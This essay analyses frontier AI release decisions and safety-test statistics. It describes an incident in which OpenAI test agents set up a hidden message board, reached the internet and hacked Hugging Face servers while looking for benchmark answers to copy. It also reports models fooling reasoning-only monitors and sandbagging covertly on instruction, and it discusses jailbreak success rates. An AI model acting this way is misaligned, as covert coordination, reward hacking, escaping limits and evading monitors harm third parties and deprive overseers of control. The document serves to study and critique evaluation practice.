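In July 2026, a test that OpenAI was running to measure danger created danger itself. All of these arguments, however, are based on the assumption that danger begins at release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have, to find out what they could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

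The trouble had started during training in May. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. One agent left a note there asking the others for a missing file. Over the next weeks, agents used the service as a message board and found a way to make it fetch pages from the internet. By July 4 they had overloaded it until it stopped working. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the company resumed its tests.

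By July 8 the agents were online again and had a new message board. They found Hugging Face login credentials that people had exposed on the internet, used two previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and gained administrator-level control of several clusters of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day.

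Many of the test's problems may have had no solution. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for answers to copy instead of giving up. Most had already worked out the flag by cheating, but some had read online that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

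Nobody had asked for any of this, so it was misbehaviour rather than misuse, but it still matters to the argument for release. OpenAI had a warning, as it did with GPT-4o. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know that the message board existed. A company can therefore hold the relevant evidence and make its decision without it, a problem that better tests would not fix.

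OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the incident is only weak evidence against the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents involved. It is much stronger evidence against the assumption that a company can safely measure a model's abilities with the safeguards turned down. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, which left out the warning in May.

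OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and also kept one large run on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave Astra's possible Critical rating as a second reason for caution.

### Astra: more dangerous, better behaved and harder to watch

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra reached this level and released it less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

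OpenAI's case on misuse relied on safeguards. The company considered whether Astra would make three disasters easier to bring about: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems costing billions. It first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to add vetted defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that tasks running through its developer interface would then stop. A company willing to disrupt paying customers' work is probably taking the danger seriously. Together with the test results, this makes the case on misuse look fairly strong,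 provided the safeguards hold up against attackers who have more time than the testers had.

The case on misbehaviour is weaker. OpenAI watches for it partly by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less than its predecessor's. One reason is that Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol can solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. Astra can also control its written reasoning better when asked. When OpenAI told the models to follow a rule in it, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%.

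OpenAI said it was still confident in releasing Astra because its tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In effect, it accepted that monitoring would catch a smaller share of misbehaviour in exchange for less misbehaviour overall. This can reduce the number of cases that go undetected. If one model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 90% of the cases, it misses ten. If a better model misbehaves 30 times and the monitor catches 70%, it misses nine.

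But OpenAI measured part of the improvement by monitoring the models' reasoning, a method that had become less reliable. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI says it judged misalignment in these tasks from the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. That can't explain the whole improvement, because in the decoy test OpenAI looked at what the models did, and Astra left the decoy alone. The monitors in OpenAI's products also have access to a model's actions, not just its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy and hide the attack, Astra often fooled a monitor that saw only its reasoning, but a monitor that saw everything caught it every time.

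OpenAI also tested whether it could detect sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. It told both models to get some questions about dangerous knowledge wrong and to hide what they were doing. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result gives no reason to think it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI's finding that Astra is below the Critical level in biology assumes that the model tried its best on the biology tests. Unreliable monitoring therefore also weakens the simplest argument for release, that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

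In *GPT-6 Astra*, an article for the trade site eWeek, Gonzales (2026) sensibly concludes that businesses may need their own logs, access controls and human approvals instead of relying on the model's reasoning as a record. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It has not given a figure for the limit, so outsiders will not be able to tell when a model reaches it.

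### Do companies explain why their results imply safety?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why those results showed that the models were safe. The same criticism applies to most of these decisions. OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests and had done well on the other, yet the company concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing any of them with human performance. OpenAI also said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but one model had solved 70% of them,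 and OpenAI never said what score it would consider dangerous.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were getting less out of their models than a determined user would. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the score on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised a score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 just by counting several attempts instead of one. He accepted that Meta's model had not been dangerous, but he objected that Meta had reached that conclusion by bad reasoning and would have cleared a dangerous model the same way.

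He asked companies to say how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. By that standard, OpenAI's report on Astra is a clear improvement. For each of its main biology tests, OpenAI gives a score that would concern it and explains where the number came from, usually the performance of human experts. Based on those scores, OpenAI treated Astra as High. That is an easier decision than the opposite one, because a company that wrongly decides its model is dangerous adds some unnecessary safeguards but hurts no one.

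The harder claim to support is that Astra is not at the Critical level in biology. OpenAI used four tests for this, including one on predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. Astra's best score on that test was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI admits that the experiments behind the tests are less directly relevant to a real threat than the work they stand in for. Critics can at least see what to disagree with, which they could not in the reports on o3. It is still unclear how many of the four tests a model would have to pass before OpenAI concluded that it had reached the Critical level.

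Elsewhere, OpenAI still makes the kind of claim that Stein-Perlman criticized in his original post. Astra found the cause of 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research, each of which had taken the company's researchers hours or days. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for concern about AI that improves itself, but it gives no number for that threshold when it discusses the result.

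Anthropic has gone further in changing the form of its argument. Under its current policy, it regularly publishes Risk Reports, and when it releases a significantly more capable model, it has to explain how that model affects the earlier analysis. This organises the argument around kinds of harm instead of tests, which is much closer to what Stein-Perlman wanted. Anthropic also states how confident it is, and it held its conclusion on whether Mythos Preview could dramatically speed up AI research "with less confidence than for any prior model". The remaining weakness is vague wording, because a "very low" risk of catastrophe might mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and people who would accept a one-in-a-million risk might refuse the higher one.

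OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that something is acceptably safe. The company called such cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. When the paper came out, OpenAI had again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. That pause began on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended on October 1.

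OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, turned some of this into procedure. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. This responds directly to the weakness that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because somebody now has to defend a decision well before release.

The quality of the reviews will depend on who can reject a safety case. In the nuclear industry, an outside regulator reads the operator's case and can reject it, whereas at OpenAI a committee of the company's own board oversees the leaders' decision. A company that wants to release a model can write a persuasive safety case, much as it can write a persuasive system card. The best protection is to let critics read the whole argument and challenge its weakest premise. Critics could not do this for Astra because OpenAI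 published only a summary of its safeguards report.

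## How much a test result can prove about rare harm

The argument for release starts from the premise that the tests could have revealed any serious harm the model could cause. Whether that is true depends mostly on how often the harm occurs. A company that sends a model 500 dangerous requests will almost certainly notice a failure that happens one time in 20 and miss one that happens one time in a million. For rates in between, elementary statistics gives a fairly exact probability of noticing the failure.

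### What a clean result shows

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a company fears that a model responds harmfully to a share *p* of some kind of request, and would accept a lower share, *rp*, where *r* is a number between 0 and 1. It sends the model *n* such requests and sees no harm. If the feared rate is the true one, each request has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing harmlessly, so the whole test comes back clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the acceptable rate, the probability is (1 − *rp*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

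Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

The company then multiplies its odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the feared rate. Kaur measures evidence in bits, each of which halves or doubles the odds.

Suppose a company tests a model on 520 requests, the size of a widely used public test set called AdvBench, and *r* is 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the feared one. If the feared harm rate is 1%, a clean result has a 0.5% chance at that rate and a 7.4% chance at half of it. The ratio is 0.073, which provides 3.8 bits of evidence and turns even odds into odds of about 14 to 1 against the feared rate. If the feared rate is 0.1%, the two chances are 59% and 77%. The ratio is 0.77, so the clean result provides only 0.38 bits. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the feared one should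 now have a probability of about 44%.

In the 1% case, a clean result would be surprising at either rate, so anyone who saw one should suspect that the true rate is lower than both. This is a good reason to report an upper bound as well. Zero harmful responses in 520 requests means, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. (Dividing three by the number of requests gives a quick approximation.) The bound holds however rare the harm is, but a bound of one in 174 is far too high to be useful if the harm would be intolerable at one in a million.

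The same formula shows how many requests a company needs to test. When *p* is small, ln Λ is about −*np*(1 − *r*), so multiplying the odds by a factor τ takes about −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)] clean requests. To halve the odds, a company needs 138 clean requests if the feared rate is 1%, 1,386 if it is 0.1%, and about 1.4 million if it is one in a million.

How far the odds should move depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. By Kaur's rule, the regulator should allow the release only once the odds have fallen to 1 to 100. That takes 915 clean requests if the feared rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

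Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can move the odds within a given testing budget. If a company can run at most 100,000 requests, a clean result cannot halve the odds for any feared rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Repackaging the results can't raise the ceiling. A stricter rule about what counts as harm can help, because it counts more responses as harmful and so changes the rate being tested.

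Rates this low matter because so many people use these models. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will occur about 100 times in a billion. A test of 520 requests would miss it 99.995% of the time, and even a test of a million requests would miss it nine times in ten. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while companies' models process billions a day. A hundred tasteless jokes in a billion conversations would hardly matter, but even one working recipe for a pathogen may be unacceptable.

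Safety tests are still useful, and Kaur wrote the paper partly to answer critics who think they are worthless. AdvBench is large enough to cut the odds of a 1% harm rate by a factor of ten, a claim Kaur considers "stronger than anything current system cards assert". A lot of everyday misuse probably happens at rates like that. But it is a mistake to use the same kind of result as evidence about catastrophic misuse, which everyone hopes is far rarer. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card's chapter on misbehaviour, saying that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

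### One failure against a clean result

On the question of how often a model fails, a single failure outweighs the harmless responses in the same test only when the feared rate, *p*, is low. If a test of *n* requests produces exactly one harmful response, the likelihood ratio is (1/*r*) × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With *r* at 0.5 and 520 requests, the failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and the 519 harmless responses lower them. At very low feared rates, the harmless responses barely change the odds. At a feared rate of 1%, they lower the odds by more than the failure raises them, because a model that bad would normally have failed about five times.

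The table gives Kaur's figures for 520 requests, with a last row worked out in the same way.

| Feared harm rate | Clean result | One harmful response | Clean requests needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards acceptable | 2.77 bits towards acceptable | 138 |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards acceptable | 0.63 bits towards unsafe | 1,386 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards acceptable | 0.96 bits towards unsafe | 13,862 |
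| One in a million | 0.0004 bits towards acceptable | 1.00 bit towards unsafe | About 1.4 million |

The clean result is stronger evidence than the failure when the feared rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker when the rate is below that. A bigger test lowers this threshold, to about seven in a million for 100,000 requests.

Kaur emphasizes that, at 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because at 1% both results support the acceptable rate. They support opposite conclusions only below about 0.27%, so a clean result outweighs a contradictory failure only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

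A single failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result about whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. If a red team repeatedly gets working instructions for a nerve agent, the model can produce them, unless the team has misjudged the instructions. A clean result leaves the question almost as open as it was before the test. When a harm is so severe that even one successful misuse is unacceptable, a company usually needs to know whether the model can produce the output at all.

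### Red teams that break everything

Suppose a red team spends a week on each model and breaks nine out of ten unsafe ones. It also breaks nine out of ten safe ones, perhaps because it counts any forbidden answer as a success, including facts from a school chemistry textbook. If the team then fails to break a new model, the company should conclude nothing about whether that model is safe. The team had a 10% chance of failing either way, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

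Suppose another team breaks nine out of ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones. If this team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, or 3.2 bits. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence at a feared rate of 0.1%. Five failures in a row by a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones would provide slightly less evidence than the first team's single failure. Kaur invented these rates for illustration, but whatever the rates, the value of a failed attack depends on the difference between the two, and companies usually report only one.

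To estimate both, a company would need its red team to test one model it knows to be dangerous and another it knows to be acceptable. The dangerous one is easier to supply, and Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Four outside organisations found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra's safeguards. That result would be much easier to interpret if we knew how often the same organisations defeat weaker safeguards with the same time and access.

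Kaur also warns against counting every message from an adaptive attacker as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. The same applies to the 2,638 failed attacks on OpenAI's dots, because the automated attacker revised each email as it went. If the attempts had been independent, the company could have been 95% confident that fewer than about one in 880 such emails would work, but they were not, so the evidence is weaker. A harm rate also depends on both the model and the method of attack, and human testers had more success against dots than the automated attacker did.

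### Ten attempts instead of one

Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks applies to a single attempt. If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). With 30 attempts, the chance is 93%.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An average of 8.5% could mean that every jailbreak works 8.5% of the time, or that 8.5% of jailbreaks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, someone who picks one jailbreak and repeats it ten times has the same 8.5% chance of success as someone who tries it once. The more jailbreaks differ in how well they work, the less an attacker gains from repeating one. An attacker who switches between unrelated jailbreaks will come closer to the 59% expected from ten independent attempts, and one who learns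 from each refusal could exceed it.

The simple calculation, which treats attempts as independent, can greatly overstate how often repeated prompt injections succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by the eighth. Presumably some test scenarios are very hard to break however often the attacker tries.

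The 59% also leaves out the classifiers and other protections that OpenAI puts around the model in its products. If these protections stopped nine in ten of the jailbreaks that got past the model, ten independent attempts would succeed about 8% of the time, and a ban after the third attempt would reduce that further. The 59% therefore shouldn't be quoted as an ordinary user's chance of getting help with an attack, but it is a good reason not to treat a refusal rate above 90% as strong protection when an attacker can keep trying without penalty.

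Bans do little when many people each ask once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, much as if one user had asked 10,000 times or 10,000 users had each asked once, and the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but reached 63.9% with repetition, a difference between the two models that a test with one answer per request would have missed.

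### Whether attack success rates can be compared

Researchers and companies often use attack success rates to rank models, defences or jailbreaks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support such rankings. They say two rates can be compared only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and the tests measure that quantity accurately.

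Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of attacks on Llama 2, where the reported success rates were 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older one called GCG. Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of working will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so most of the difference could come from the extra tries. They then took the harmful requests from a study comparing 17 jailbreak methods and repeated each request 50 times without a jailbreak. At a setting that makes the model's answers very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, with a different grader.

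Even when the counting is the same, the grader can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose two models each respond harmfully to half of a set of attacks, and a grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. If its mistakes are mostly missed harm on one model and mostly false alarms on the other, it can report attack success rates of 46% and 60%. The prompts can also be flawed. One study's "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Among the study's ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

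In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how researchers decide that a response is harmful. Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the grader. The team then applied eight graders from these papers to the same responses from two Llama models. One team member also labelled all 1,040 responses to the GCG attack by hand and found that the attack had succeeded in 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's, a negligible difference.

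The graders' own rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two graders flagged it for violence and two others classified it as parody.

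These errors are especially damaging in tests for rare harm. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 responses that the human had labelled harmful, although 23 of those concerned misinformation, for which it has no category. A grader that misses harm at that rate would make a 1% harm rate look like 0.27%. A clean result on 520 requests would then provide about one bit of evidence instead of 3.8. False alarms make harmful responses harder to find. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, people have to read about 100 harmless responses for every harmful one they find.

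Large differences are more likely than small ones to hold up despite these faults. All eight graders in the study by Wan and colleagues found that an attack which disables refusals inside the model outperformed GCG by 58 to 91 percentage points, although the experiment used two old, small models, and one person's labels can't settle what is harmful. A comparison such as OpenAI's, which gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same prompts, also avoids some of these faults, even if the choice of prompts favoured Astra. Rates from two companies' system cards are much harder to compare, because the prompts, the number of attempts and the graders may all differ. These criticisms don't apply to red-teaming that looks for new kinds of failure without trying to measure how common they are, which Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt.

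### What the limits assume, and how far a company can get round them

Kaur's formulas treat the requests in a test as roughly independent, but people who write test sets often produce many variations on one template. If each template has 25 variations and the responses to them have a correlation of only 0.1, then 520 requests carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Companies don't always publish enough to make this correction. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the relevant figure is the number of bad responses, which could have been anywhere from four to 20 out of 1,640.

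The formulas also assume a fixed scoring rule, and they apply to real use only if the prompts represent what real users ask. Kaur had to assume the harm rates too, because few people have measured them, and does not claim that any particular category, such as biological weapons, is too rare to test. The budget of 100,000 requests is another assumption. A large company could probably afford more but might struggle to write that many distinct requests.

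Kaur names one discovery that would move the boundary, a way of searching for failures that takes less than ten times the work when failures are ten times rarer. Angell and colleagues offer a partial candidate called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it fails often, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They then collect the copy's harmful answers and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy. If the copy responds harmfully half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's harm rate is about one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of that size with 500 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many.

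Importance sampling reduces the amount of testing needed, but it doesn't refute Kaur, whose limit applies to tests that find no harmful answers. Importance sampling works because it produces harmful answers to study. It is also unclear whether the reduction grows as failures become rarer. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated that a model called Phi-4 would respond harmfully five times in a trillion, a figure no ordinary test could check. The method also requires the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

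A precise estimate for one request can also be a poor guide to the risk from a similar one. Phi-4's estimated chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was less than one in a million. When another AI model reworded the question, without trying to make it a jailbreak, the chance rose to 19%.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, deal with this variation by forecasting from many queries. They estimate how likely each query is to draw out the harmful behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous to the worst query in a larger set. In tests on dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000 and came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. For convenience, most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, so they understate the ways a model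 could help. Across a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts of the worst query were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, which attackers have reason to break because they change their queries when the old ones stop working.

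## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

A failure rate, however precisely a company measures it, describes only the conversations in the test. Applying it to the public depends on premise 2, that the model will behave in use much as it did in the tests. For that to be true, the test conversations must resemble the ones users will have, and the model must behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. Exam questions can mislead because they are unlike anything users ask, even if the model answers them as it would for a user. Even an exact copy of a user's conversation can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and becomes more careful.

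### Replaying real conversations

Instead of testing a model on prompts picked for being hard, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use the unreleased model to replay a random sample of real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Sample messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard the rest.
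2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

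A forecast is easy to prove wrong because it can be compared with what happens after release. If a company forecasts 16 harmful replies in every 100,000 and its graders then find 160, anyone can see that the forecast was wrong, provided the company publishes both numbers. What users do after release cannot contradict a 91.5% refusal rate on a set of old jailbreaks, because that rate describes only how the model responded to those jailbreaks.

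The OpenAI team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, extremism and help with crime, and nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing the output of a tool. For GPT-5.4, the newest model, the team registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The main results use the April forecasts, which could not have been fitted to the outcomes but were made after the release. The results for the earlier models are reconstructions.

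### How good the forecasts were

The simulation and OpenAI's hard prompts, which OpenAI builds from badly handled conversations, can be compared only on harmful content, where both methods apply. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a behaviour changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so they couldn't predict a rise or a fall. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. The simulation is probably the better method, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

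Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
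| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts for wrongdoing are excellent, and a company would want to know before release that its new model will misreport tool results three times as often. The other forecasts are poor. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each method by how probable it made the observed counts and got a p-value of 0.66, meaning a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two times in three. The March forecasts did no better, with a p-value of 0.64.

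Assuming no change is a strong baseline because nine of the 20 behaviours changed less than 1.5-fold. Among the 11 that changed more, the simulation came closer than that assumption in eight. Forecasts are most useful for behaviours that change more, though a company can't tell in advance which ones will.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. This overstates how well the forecasts work, because a method can earn a high correlation just by separating common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, their published figures give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

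The largest error was for the browser trick in the last row, which the team calls calculator hacking. It occurred 21 times as often as the simulation had forecast, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings. Most of the largest errors did come from there, and with a perfect copy of the real product the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team has since corrected a mismatch that it thinks was the main cause. That is encouraging, but confirming it will take another blind forecast.

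Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit of a simulated release of that model detected it without being given a description of it. A replay can evidently reveal that a behaviour exists even when it predicts its frequency poorly.

### What a replay leaves out

The conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, the Codex coding agent, the interface for outside developers (the API) and any conversation with an attached file. A careful fraudster has good reason to opt out of data sharing or use a temporary chat, and someone automating a scam would probably use the API. Deliberate misuse therefore seems likely to be more common in the missing traffic than in the conversations studied, though there is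 no way to check this from the study.

Even for the traffic it covers, a replay doesn't measure what users did with the model's replies. A reply counted as help with violent wrongdoing may have gone to a thriller writer. The same graders also assess the replay and the real conversations, so if they miss half of the harmful replies in each, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast.

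A replay also stops after one reply, so it misses what happens when an attacker rephrases a refused request. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates were for average traffic, which includes few attackers.

The biggest problem for predicting misuse may be that old conversations come from users of an older model. Few criminals would have asked GPT-5.2 to break into a well-protected browser, because it probably couldn't have done it. Conversations with GPT-5.2 are therefore weak evidence of how often people will ask Astra to do this. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about sudden jumps in what models can do. A replay also misses very rare failures, like any other test of its size.

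Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the damage that the company is trying to forecast. The team therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a record of what real tools had returned. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Without the code and the record, it had chosen the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

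OpenAI used this method when it replayed employees' coding tasks with Astra, and the simulated run won 42.6% of the time. Serious flags fell by about half compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, so an overall improvement can hide one behaviour getting worse. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a guide to risks inside the company, because its employees' work differs from the public's.

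### Public chats as a substitute

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let the collectors publish their chats. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic.

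WildChat did surprisingly well for data that old. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covers three of the models, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT data. Tests using WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the newest conversations were more than a year old. But some errors were large. For Sheahan and Carroll, 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An outside group could use it to catch a large deterioration that a company had not reported, but it is too imprecise to confirm a modest improvement.

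Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. For misbehaviour by the model itself, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, which could be due to chance. WildChat is much worse at predicting agentic behaviours, because about two-thirds of the replayed conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. People who agreed to have their chats published are presumably also less likely to plan a crime in them.

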